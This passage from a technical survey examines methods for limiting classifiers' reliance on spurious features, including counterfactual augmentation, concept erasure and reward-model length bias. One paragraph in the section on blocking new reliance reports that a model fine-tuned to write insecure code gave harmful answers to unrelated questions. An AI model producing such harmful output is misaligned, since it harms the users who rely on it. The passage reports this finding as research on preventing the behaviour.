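error on the labels + λ · average over tokens j of (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τⱼ)²

Here τⱼ is the target effect for token j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.9 with the token and 0.5 without it, so the token's effect is 0.40. The penalty is (0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.09 with a target of 0.10, and 0.40² = 0.16 with a target of zero. Because the penalty applies to each text separately, it pushes the classifier toward the target effect in every text, not just on average. This suits a film score better than a word like "not", whose effect depends on the words around it.

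The experiments used a second version, which Bansal and Sharma chose because it is easier to scale and optimize. It copies each training example, switches the token in the copy, and relabels the copy at random so that the labels change by τ on average:

- **Adding the token.** Positive labels stay positive. Negative labels become positive with probability τ/p₂, where p₂ is the share of negative labels among texts without the token.
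- **Removing the token.** Negative labels stay negative. Positive labels become negative with probability τ/p₁, where p₁ is the share of positive labels among texts with the token.

Bansal and Sharma's supplement prints τ/p₂ in both places, but only τ/p₁ makes the second change equal τ.

In the 200 invented film reviews, τ is 0.10. Of the 110 reviews without the token, 79.5 are negative on average, so p₂ is 0.723 and adding the token changes about 13.8% of the negative labels. Of the 90 reviews with the token, 78.5 are positive on average, so p₁ is 0.872 and removing the token changes about 11.5% of the positive labels.

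| Copies | Number | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token added | 110 | 30.5 (27.7%) | 41.5 (37.7%) |
| Token removed | 90 | 78.5 (87.2%) | 69.5 (77.2%) |

The originals and copies together contain 200 texts with the token, of which 120 are positive, and 200 without it, of which 100 are positive. The share of positive texts is therefore exactly 0.10 higher with the token. Every text now appears once with the token and once without it, so the rest of the wording no longer confounds the comparison.

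This holds only if the copies count as much as the originals. In the experiments, each copy had a tenth of the weight of an original. At that weight, the difference in the invented data falls from 0.59 to only 0.50, or to 0.49 with a target of zero, where every copy keeps its label. These differences are not the effect the classifier learns, because it also uses the wording, but they show that the choice of target barely changes the training data.

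### Results with BERT

Bansal and Sharma compared the methods on three datasets:

- **Planted token.** These are the comments with "Treated" or "Untreated" in front, with a true effect of 50 points and an overlap of 5%.
- **"Kill".** These are real comments, with "kill" as the token. To strengthen its link with toxicity, Bansal and Sharma discarded 95% of the comments that contained "kill" but that a helper classifier judged harmless.
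- **Film reviews.** A token marks high scores, and low scores are deleted. There were only 1,354 training reviews.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The estimated targets come from the Riesz method.

| Method | Planted: total | Planted: group average | "Kill": total | "Kill": group average | Films: total | Films: group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.77 | 51.00 | 79.38 | 65.24 | 88.98 | 56.25 |
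| Token deletion | 82.80 | 61.23 | 78.40 | 66.02 | 78.71 | 76.83 |
| Zero target | 87.01 | 51.95 | 78.87 | 65.88 | 89.33 | 68.00 |
| Estimated target | 87.62 | 52.39 | 79.66 | 66.25 | 89.38 | 63.36 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the estimated target gives a good tradeoff between average group accuracy and total accuracy, and that the results show it is important not to remove a token's effect completely. The comparison with ordinary training partly supports these conclusions. The estimated target raised average group accuracy on all three datasets, by 7.1 points on film reviews, and total accuracy never fell by more than 0.15 points.

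The partial target's advantage over the zero target is much less clear. On the two comment datasets, it is below one point for both total accuracy and average group accuracy, and for average group accuracy it is only slightly larger than its standard error. On film reviews, total accuracy is practically equal, and the zero target has higher average group accuracy.

They repeated the tests with DistilBERT. The next table shows the accuracy with the estimated target minus the accuracy with the zero target, in points.

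| Data | BERT: total | BERT: group average | DistilBERT: total | DistilBERT: group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted token | +0.61 | +0.44 | +1.01 | −3.03 |
| "Kill" | +0.79 | +0.37 | +0.90 | +1.01 |
| Film reviews | +0.05 | −4.64 | +1.79 | −5.06 |

Training with the estimated target gave higher total accuracy than training with the zero target in all six comparisons, but lower average group accuracy in three. One would expect this if the estimated target simply left the classifier more reliant on the token. The estimated target did better on both measures with both models only on the "kill" dataset.

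Even BERT's advantage of 0.79 points is small, at about seven comments in a test set of 844. The paper gives the test set's size as 2,000, but the reported group accuracies fit 844. The word "kill" should mislead a classifier most on non-toxic comments that contain it, and the test set has 46 of these. Accuracy on them was 10.1% with the estimated target, 11.6% with the zero target and 15.2% with "kill" deleted. Even the classifier that never saw "kill" got most of them wrong, so the other words in these comments must cause most of the errors, and adjusting the effect of "kill" could not have helped much.

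With the planted token, partial control had almost no room to improve total accuracy. The token's true effect is so large that a comment with it always has at least a 50% chance of a positive label, and a comment without it has at most a 50% chance. No strategy can therefore be expected to beat predicting a positive label only when the token is present, which gives a total accuracy of 87.94% on the test set. Ordinary training had already reached 87.77%.

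Planted words are also poor substitutes for natural cues. *CausalSent* (2025) plants the word "artichoke" in a similar test and acknowledges that the setting is very artificial. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* says that its planted tokens fail to capture cues such as style, word choice and discourse.

### The zero target did not remove the effect

The zero target is meant to remove a feature's effect completely, but the planted-token results show that it did not. Bansal and Sharma made the token match a property of the text, then reversed it at random in 5% of comments. A classifier that ignored the token could not predict which comments were reversed, so its output could match the token in at most about 95% of comments. The group accuracies imply that the classifier trained with the zero target matched it in about 98%, so it must still have been using the token.

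| Method (BERT, planted token) | Output matches the token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% |
| Estimated target | 98% |
| Zero target | 98% |
| Token deletion | 87% |

The low weight on the copies is a likely reason. Bansal and Sharma do not report the effects that the finished classifiers learned, so readers cannot check how close either classifier came to its target. The comparison is therefore between two classifiers that both kept a large part of the effect. Deletion is the only method in the table that guarantees that the token itself has zero effect.

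The film results support partial control more than the comparison of targets suggests. Both versions of FEAG were about as accurate overall as ordinary training and much more accurate on average across groups, while deletion lowered overall accuracy by about ten points. Some intermediate level of reliance on the feature was useful, but the estimated effect was not clearly the best target.

### How many exceptions make deletion better

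The results for the four groups of film reviews show what each method gained and lost. "No token" means that Bansal and Sharma deleted a low score from the review. The accuracies are consistent with the group sizes in the first row.

| Method (BERT) | Negative, no token | Negative, token | Positive, no token | Positive, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test reviews | 521 | 63 | 77 | 507 |
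| Ordinary training | 98.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 99.9 |
| Estimated target | 95.5 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 99.3 |
| Zero target | 94.6 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 97.3 |
| Token deletion | 82.0 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.7 |

The two middle groups are the minority groups and make up 140 of 1,168 reviews, or 12%. Which method has the highest total accuracy depends on this share.

Suppose that the accuracy within each group stays the same and that the two minority groups are equally common, as are the two majority groups. The estimated target is then right on 97.4% of majority reviews and 29.3% of minority reviews. Deletion is right on 79.3% and 74.3%. If q is the minority share, the two methods have equal total accuracy when

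97.4(1 − q) + 29.3q = 79.3(1 − q) + 74.3q

Compared with the estimated target, deletion loses 18.1 points of accuracy on the majority and gains 45.0 on the minority. Deletion is therefore more accurate overall only when the minority share exceeds q = 18.1/(18.1 + 45.0), or about 29%. Repeating this calculation for every pair of methods gives the range of minority shares in which each method is most accurate.

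| Most accurate method | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | below 10% | below 4% |
| Estimated target | 10% to 12% | 4% to 22% |
| Zero target | 12% to 33% | 22% to 46% |
| Token deletion | above 33% | above 46% |

With BERT, the estimated target is best only in a narrow range, which happens to end at about the share in the test set. With DistilBERT, the range is much wider. The exact boundaries are uncertain because results vary between runs and the minority groups are small. In one group, a single review changes the accuracy by 1.6 points.

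For both models, though, the best choice changes from ordinary training to FEAG and then to deleting the token as exceptions become more common. A developer has a reason to keep much of the token's effect if they expect one case in ten to be an exception, but should delete the token if they expect half to be.

Deleting the score might also have reduced accuracy less with more training data. The classifiers were trained on 1,354 reviews and read at most 256 tokens of each. Without the score, BERT was right on 78.7% of reviews, while predicting from the score alone would have been right on 88%. The classifier that Ross and colleagues tested on film reviews was right on 95.9%. Its input included any scores in the text, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a better-trained classifier would depend less on them. This agrees with Khani and Liang's finding that deletion reduces accuracy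 most when labels are scarce.

### Where the film labels come from

The film labels come from the reviewers' own scores, whereas FEAG assumes that labels come from annotators who read the text. According to a copy of the dataset's documentation hosted by Hugging Face, a review is negative if its author gave the film at most 4 out of 10 and positive if the author gave it at least 7. The "8/10" in the text usually repeats the score that determined the label.

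The token is evidence about the label but does not cause it, so its true effect in the strict sense is zero. The Riesz estimate of 52.5 points is therefore a sensible target only for reviews from places where people use scores the same way.

The labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, which few reviewers would contradict, so it is unclear why 12% of the reviews are exceptions. Some may mention the score the reviewer gave another film. Others may contain no score, because Bansal and Sharma searched for strings such as "9/" and "4/", which also occur in "9/11" and "24/7". If they did not filter these out, some exceptions are search errors rather than misleading scores. A better search would then find fewer exceptions, and the real scores would predict the labels more reliably.

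The dataset also contains few of the ambiguous reviews for which partial control should be most useful. It leaves out reviews with ratings between 4 and 7, and Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes the rest as "highly polar". A test with more ambiguous reviews could favor partial control more.

The large target also explains some of FEAG's errors. Among the test reviews without the token, 87% are negative. If the training reviews are similar, a target of 52.5 points means that about 60% (0.525/0.87) of the negative reviews are labeled positive in the copies with the token added. Training on these copies pushes the classifier to label a negative text with a high score as positive more often than not. With a target of zero, the copies stay negative. Consistent with this, the classifier trained with the estimated target was right on 15.3% of negative reviews with a high score,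 compared with 33.3% for the one trained with the zero target.

### What happens when the target is wrong

An overestimated target can strengthen a classifier's reliance on a feature instead of reducing it. Bansal and Sharma also trained BERT with the less reliable propensity estimates as targets. For the planted token, the estimate was wrong by about 31 points, and the resulting classifier's predictions matched the token in every test comment. For "kill", the target was 36.3 points, compared with the Riesz estimate of 15.8. The resulting classifier misclassified all 46 non-toxic comments containing "kill", and its total and average group accuracy were both lower than with ordinary training.

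On the film reviews, the propensity estimate was 45.1 points, between the other two targets, but the classifier trained with it had a higher average group accuracy than those trained with either of the others.

| Target for film reviews (points) | Total accuracy | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.33 | 68.00 |
| 45.1 | 88.81 | 71.21 |
| 52.5 | 89.38 | 63.36 |

The middle target did not give the middle result that would be expected if the target controlled the learned effect smoothly. This may be partly because the propensity estimates varied by about ten points between runs. Three runs on a small dataset are too few to show how the results depend on the target.

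Kumar and colleagues tested AutoACER, their method for regulating several features at once, with a range of deliberately wrong targets. The true effect was zero, but even targets above 0.5 often barely changed average group accuracy or the learned effect. They present this as robustness to errors in the estimated effect. This result is worrying for partial control, because a target that hardly changes the learned effect cannot be used to set it.

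The printed form of their penalty suggests a possible explanation. It compares the output for each text with the output after switching the feature, and uses the same target whether the switch adds the feature or removes it. If the learned effect is d and the target is e, the gap is d − e in one direction and −d − e in the other. When both directions are equally common, the average penalty is

½(d − e)² + ½(−d − e)² = d² + e²

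This is smallest at d = 0 for any target, so if the code follows the printed formula, AutoACER pushes the effect toward zero when the feature is present in about half of the texts.

Results on CivilComments fit this explanation. When race and toxicity agreed 99% of the time, the estimated effect of race reached 0.22 or 0.27, depending on the estimator. Kumar and colleagues rounded their estimates to a short list of values, so either estimate would give a target of 0.3. Yet they report that AutoACER reduced the learned effect to nearly zero. This was the right outcome if race should have no effect on the label, but it supports removing an effect rather than keeping part of it.

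### Limiting how much sensitive wording a classifier may use

Another form of partial control limits which words a classifier can use. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, applied it to wording that reveals a person's gender. They argue that a classifier should ignore such wording when it does not help with the task and use as little of it as possible when it does. Their method has three steps:

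1. A first network learns to predict gender from a selection of the words in a text. It gives each word a probability of being in that selection.
2. A second network learns the actual task, such as detecting toxic comments, and also selects the words it needs.
3. A penalty discourages the second network from selecting words that are strongly linked to gender.

The method measures a word's importance as −log(1 − probability of selection). If e_g is its importance for gender, e_t its importance for the task and A the chosen threshold, the penalty is

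e_t + (e_g − A) if e_g is above A, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.7, so that A = −log(0.3) = 1.20. If the first network selects "mother" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, then e_g is 2.30 and e_t is 1.61. The penalty is 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71. A word that the first network selects with probability 0.6 has no penalty.

The first network stays fixed while the second trains, so the second can reduce the penalty only by reducing e_t. The method therefore discourages a word far above the threshold as strongly as one just above it. The threshold determines which words the method discourages, and a separate multiplier determines how strongly. FEAG instead sets a target for the size of each token's effect.

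He et al. tested the method on 125,071 comments and 393,423 short biographies, using LSTMs, an older type of neural network. They measured toxicity detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. The method left the toxicity score unchanged at 0.73 and lowered the score for predicting gender from 0.56 to 0.37. Adversarial training, which is meant to remove gender information from the network's internal features, lowered the gender score to 0.22 but also lowered the toxicity score to 0.46.

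The classifier had to choose among 28 professions for each biography. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for an erasure method and 36.1% for adversarial training. The typical gap between men and women in the share whose profession was correctly identified fell from 0.184 to 0.054, compared with 0.095 for the erasure method.

Selective control did better than the removal methods tested in these comparisons, but the methods differ in more than how much gender information they remove. A test of several thresholds is closer to a matched comparison. A higher threshold allows more gender-related wording. Each cell below gives the toxicity score followed by the gender score.

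| Share of words the classifier may select | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.64 / 0.28 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.73 / 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.62 / 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.46 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.18 |

When the classifier could select 70% of the words, allowing more gender-related wording improved toxicity detection. When it could select fewer, changing the limit on gender-related wording made little difference. The most permissive setting had the best toxicity detection score, and no setting removed gender-related wording completely. The experiment therefore shows a tradeoff only at 70%, and it doesn't show whether a partial limit is better than a complete one.

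A threshold also cannot determine which words the classifier should use. In one comment about refugees, the method dropped "lip" but kept "homosexuals" as evidence of toxicity. He et al. consider this fair because the word often appears in homophobic comments. Bansal and Sharma found a large effect for "gay" in a similar dataset and saw this as a possible sign of annotator bias. Both words help predict the labels, but the researchers disagree about whether a classifier should reproduce those labels.

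### Evidence from newer language models

BERT has 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and DistilBERT has about half as many. Both are very small by current standards. A search in December 2026 found no study that repeated Bansal and Sharma's comparison on current language models.

*FiLoRA* (2026) lets users adjust how much a fine-tuned model relies on particular features. In tests that suppressed spurious features step by step, the model's performance declined more gradually than with ordinary fine-tuning. This indicates that the model relied less on those features, but it does not show how much reliance would give the highest accuracy.

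Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, compared ordinary predictions with predictions made after removing the spurious feature's effect, using six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. After training, their method edits each input to create a version with every possible value of the spurious feature, then averages the model's predictions across the versions. If the edits change nothing else, the average doesn't depend on the feature's original value.

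In the first of two tasks, the model judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the spurious feature was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the second, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the spurious feature was gender. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The math data had a similarly strong link between the user's opinion and the correct label.

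The table gives the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. "Matched" test data have the same link as the training data, "balanced" data have no link, and "reversed" data have the opposite link. The models in this table trained only on the answers, and the removal method gave all edited versions equal weight.

| Task | Method | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
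|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Ordinary prediction | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Math | Removal | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Occupation | Ordinary prediction | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation | Removal | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Larger models show the same basic tradeoff as BERT. Removing the feature discarded useful information when its link to the label stayed the same, but helped when that link disappeared or reversed. On matched data, removal hurt performance much more for math than for occupations, where the rest of the biography was enough for a good prediction.

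An intermediate effect can be best even when the link between the feature and the label weakens without reversing. Matton and colleagues assume that the feature and the relevant content are independent among examples with the same label. Under that assumption, a model trained on their occupation data shifts its log-odds by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 toward "paralegal" when the person is a woman, and by the same amount toward "attorney" when the person is a man. Suppose that only 75% of paralegals are women and 75% of attorneys are men when the model is used. The most accurate shift is then log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, or 37% of the original, and it would be zero if the link disappeared.

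Matton and colleagues did not test an intermediate shift. A developer could use their formula to choose one, but would need to know how strong the link is in the new data. Even then, someone might reject the more accurate setting for occupations, because the classifier would treat two people with identical careers differently according to their gender.

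## Erasing a feature from a model's internal representation

A developer can delete a rating such as "8/10" from a review, but can't delete the author's gender or the number of words that two sentences share. To remove features like these, developers often edit the classifier's internal representation of the text. Accuracy often falls afterward. Many erasure methods also remove other information, and a drop in accuracy caused by that is a reason to use a better method rather than to keep part of the feature.

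### Null-space projection and adversarial removal

*Iterative null-space projection* needs examples labeled for the feature. It has three steps:

1. Train a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts from the representation z whether the feature is present. The probe relies on a weighted sum, w · z.
2. Remove the direction w from every representation: z′ = z − (w · z / w · w) w. The weighted sum is now zero for every example, so this probe can no longer tell them apart.
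3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe beats guessing.

*Adversarial removal* trains the representation and a probe together. The probe learns to detect the feature, while the representation learns to support the main task and make the probe fail.

### Erasing a necessary feature

Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then used null-space projection to erase one necessary feature and one irrelevant feature.

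The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", but changing "actor" to "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the implication. High overlap is not sufficient for implication, because two sentences can contain the same words and still differ in meaning. The irrelevant feature was a "!!" that Joshi and colleagues added to the end of some second sentences.

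The researchers balanced the training data so that neither word overlap nor "!!" correlated with the label, then removed directions from the model's representation one at a time. At around 300 iterations, the probe's accuracy in detecting word overlap dropped sharply, and so did task accuracy on the minority group, such as high-overlap pairs without entailment. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on task accuracy.

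Their explanation is that a necessary feature influences the label through *composite features*, which combine it with other words. A classifier that represents "not good" as a unit has to represent "not" in some form, so erasing "not" also damages its representation of "not good".

This would also explain why balancing the data left word overlap as easy to extract as before. The classifier still needs the composites after balancing, and a probe can read the overlap from them. A linear probe detected word overlap with 90.5% accuracy before balancing and 91.5% after. For "!!", probe accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.7%, but a more sensitive measure of how easily a probe can extract a feature fell from 47.6 to 10.2. On that measure, word overlap barely changed (3.5 to 3.6).

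Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial sequences of ten symbols. A symbol whose presence reversed the correct answer stayed easy to detect even if it had no correlation with the label, whereas an irrelevant symbol became harder to detect as its correlation with the label weakened.

The fall in task accuracy is harder to interpret, because the 300 iterations may also have removed other useful information. RoBERTa-large represents a text with 1,024 numbers, so that many iterations could remove almost a third of its directions. The result for "!!" does not rule this out, because those probes removed different directions.

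### How a probe can damage the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use task information even when the feature can be identified perfectly from its own part of the representation.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for the task and one for the feature. Most examples are at (1, 2) or (−1, −2), and a few exceptions are at (−1, 4) or (1, −4). The sign of the second number always identifies the feature, so a probe can use that number alone. Its *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example, is then 2. A probe that uses the direction (1, 2) has a margin of √5, or about 2.24. Training often favors the probe with the largest margin, so the trained probe may also use the task number even though it doesn't need to.

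Projecting out the direction (1, 2) replaces the task number with 0.8 × task − 0.4 × feature. This does two kinds of damage:

- The usual examples both move to (0, 0), so their task information is gone. A second iteration would remove the only direction left and erase the exceptions too.
- A task classifier that read only the first number, and so ignored the feature, now depends on it. An example at (1, 4) gets a new task number of −0.8, which changes its prediction from positive to negative.

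To test whether this happens in practice, Kumar, Tan and Sharma started with classifiers that did not use the feature, because each was trained on examples with only one value of it. A good method should leave such a classifier unchanged. But when the feature and the label were correlated, null-space projection eventually reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on MultiNLI, where the feature was negation words. Accuracy fell below 60% on two sets of tweets, where the feature was the author's gender or race.

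Stopping the erasure early does not reliably help. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length agreed with the label 80% of the time. By the time task accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's probability by about 25 points, a larger shift than before the erasure.

Adversarial removal also left the feature in place. On MultiNLI it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and on the other datasets it made little difference. This is partly because a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the representation contains the feature. If the feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, a probe can predict the feature with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only perfect task information. A representation that also contains the feature can give the same probe accuracy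 and a larger margin on the main task, so training may produce that representation instead.

Accuracy can therefore fall after erasure because the feature was useful or because the method removed something else. Only the first is a reason to reduce a feature's effect instead of removing it entirely. The word-overlap result probably reflects some real usefulness, since Joshi and colleagues had balanced the data, and MultiNLI accuracy did not fall to chance in Kumar, Tan and Sharma's tests when the feature and the label were uncorrelated. Part of the loss in those MultiNLI tests may also come from removing useful information, because negation words are necessary for the task. The tweet results are clearer evidence that the method itself caused damage.

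### Erasing a single direction

*LEACE*, a method from 2023, erases a feature without the long series of probes. It makes the average representation the same for examples with and without the feature, while changing the representation as little as possible, so no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess. For a feature that is either present or absent, this only requires removing one direction from the representation.

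This kind of erasure can improve performance when the feature is irrelevant. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase documents' source or language from the representations that a search system compares. Search results improved most where the source or language had dominated the representation.

Results are less clear for features the task needs. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used LEACE to erase negation from BERT-base. At the sixth of its 12 layers, this cut accuracy on an inference test from 59% to 45.7%. The test ranks pairs, so guessing should give about 50%, and the model was not much better than that before the erasure. Erasing negation helped slightly on average across the deeper layers, which Billa attributes to removing misleading similarities between sentences. Billa reports that three of 11 checks failed, including this test,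 and treats the erasure analysis only as supporting evidence.

Removing one direction can still damage the task if the task uses a similar direction. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) quantify this using ρ, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Orthogonal projection leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the task direction's squared length. An oblique projection can remove the feature and keep the task direction intact, but it must stretch some other inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

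| Cosine between directions | Task direction left by ordinary projection | Minimum stretch with slanted projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 |

If two features have the same direction, no linear method can separate them. Samanta and colleagues tested small networks where two features had exactly opposite directions. Erasing one with LEACE roughly doubled the error in reconstructing the other, from 0.020 to 0.044. Scaling down only the output for the unwanted feature left the other feature's error unchanged. A developer who can adjust how the output uses a feature may therefore not need to alter the representation.

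### Preserving information about the label

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method that uses the slanted projection to remove the representation's covariance with the feature while leaving its covariance with the label unchanged. The method requires the two covariances to point in different directions.

They also prove that if a developer retrains the final linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. SPLICE and LEACE remove the same directions, so SPLICE can improve on LEACE only if the developer keeps the final classifier fixed or retrains it with a penalty.

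With a penalty, it did help. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT to recognize professors from short biographies and erased gender from its internal representation. The test data had no link between gender and profession. As that link grew stronger in the training data, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE increased in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

They also tested language models with fixed final layers. They wanted to stop the models from inferring gender from stereotypes, such as "plumber", while keeping factual cues, such as "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means no effect.

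| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models, but preserving a covariance in the representation does not control the size of an effect on the output. SPLICE raised the factual effect well above its original level in both Llama 2 models and lowered it in Llama 3. Both methods also pushed the stereotype effect slightly past zero, to a factor below 1.

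### Choosing what to erase

Some of the damage comes from the goal of erasure itself, so a better projection can't fix it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature is a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

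Suppose a classifier's score averages h for patients with a collapsed lung and l for other patients, and the tube makes no difference within either group. The average score is then 0.88h + 0.12l with a tube and 0.11h + 0.89l without, a difference of 0.77(h − l). LEACE forces these two averages to be equal, so either h equals l, which makes the score useless, or the tube must affect the score among patients with the same diagnosis.

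Their alternative removes only the linear information about the tube that remains among images with the same diagnosis. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one.

| Classifier | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

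Changing the goal recovered 76% of the linear classifier's loss. LEACE had also reversed the tube's effect on this classifier, making collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without, rather than easier.

The two-feature model shows how this happens. The stable feature X and the unreliable feature S are correlated because both follow Y, so erasing every linear trace of S leaves only the combination X − S/2. A predictor refitted to this combination gives S a negative weight. But X and S are unrelated among examples with the same Y, so erasing within each value of Y removes S and leaves X unchanged. The last three columns give the squared error for different values of a, the strength of the link between S and Y. The first two rows are the earlier results for full use and complete removal.

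| Method | Weight on X | Weight on S | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.222 |
| Erasure within each value of Y | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Erasure of every linear trace | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.389 |

If the link stays the same, erasing every trace of S raises the error by 0.500. Two thirds of that increase comes from the choice of what to erase, and a better method avoids it. The other third, from 0.333 to 0.500, comes from losing S itself, and no eraser can avoid it without keeping some of S. Better erasure therefore weakens the case for partial control where that case rests on a drop in accuracy after erasure, but not where the feature adds information that the rest of the representation lacks.

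He, Li and colleagues found that their method's advantage depends on a strong association between feature and label. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, it clearly helped linear classifiers only in the third of pairs with the strongest association, and it did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest.

Linear erasure also leaves most of the feature available to more flexible classifiers. After LEACE was applied in the tests on faces, the strongest classifiers kept at least 91% of their advantage over guessing when detecting the erased attribute among images with the same label. If nonlinear layers follow the erasure, the feature's learned effect may be far from zero. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports better task preservation for the same amount of linear leakage, but does not claim complete removal.

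Other methods try to remove nonlinear information. *MANCE* (2026) scores an eraser on how well a probe can still detect the target feature and how well it can detect other features that should survive. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes erasure adjustable by letting the developer choose how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the feature steadily harder to recover, but this setting controls how well a probe can detect the feature, not how much the feature changes the classifier's output.

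### Blocking new reliance

The fine-tuning method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocks new reliance on a feature without erasing it. In another of their tests, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code made 4.0% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions harmful. Their method reduced that to zero, while the share of insecure code, the training task, fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. Deleting labeled directions from the representation during fine-tuning left 0.5% of those answers harmful and lowered the share of insecure code to 84.8%.

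The method needs no labels to find the direction it blocks. With plenty of data, the match between that direction and the true one is at least

1 − 2m/(s√r)

where 1 is a perfect match. Here s is the strength of the spurious part of the weight change, m is the strength of the task part, and r is the number of directions over which the task part is spread. If r is 16 and s is five times m, the match is at least 0.9. If s is only half of m, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

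The spurious part is large when the correlation is unlikely under the pretrained model. The guarantee no longer holds for a natural correlation, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider appropriate because the method should not flag such a link as spurious. Film scores are probably an example, since the pretraining data already includes many reviews in which praise and high scores go together. The method is therefore unlikely to help when a natural link is useful but too strong.

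### A feature that only some classes need

A classifier with many labels may need a feature for some of them but not for others. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge the five most predictive internal features for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For 357 classes, at least one of the five was spurious, meaning that it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. One feature, which probably detects mountains, was spurious for the alpine ibex, the marmot and skis, but essential for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. Erasing it from the shared representation would stop the classifier from relying on it for the first three classes, but would also remove information needed to recognize the other three.

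Even within one class, a spurious feature can be useful. A bright flame can hide a matchstick, but it is also evidence that a matchstick is there. Singla and colleagues therefore reduced reliance on the surroundings without erasing any feature. During training, they added random noise to the parts of each image outside the object and penalized the classifier's sensitivity to those parts. Accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as with ordinary training (75.0% compared with 74.4%), while accuracy with noise over the surroundings rose from 52.0% to 63.9%. They left the noise out of randomly chosen training batches because networks that always trained with it became less accurate on ordinary images.

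## Reward models and the length of an answer

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. They train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. It is therefore a classifier whose input is a pair and whose label is the winner. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

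P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

An answer has a 50% chance of beating another with an equal score, a 73% chance if its score is 1 higher, and an 88% chance if its score is 2 higher. If a reward model adds 0.4 to an answer's score only because it is longer, that answer has a 60% chance of beating a shorter one that is just as good.

People tend to prefer longer answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a count in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset. This preference is partly sensible, because a longer answer can say more, and partly a preference for length alone. A reward model that scores content accurately can reward the extra content directly, so length helps it mainly where it scores content poorly, much as an "8/10" helps classify a review whose wording is ambiguous.

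### Holding correctness fixed

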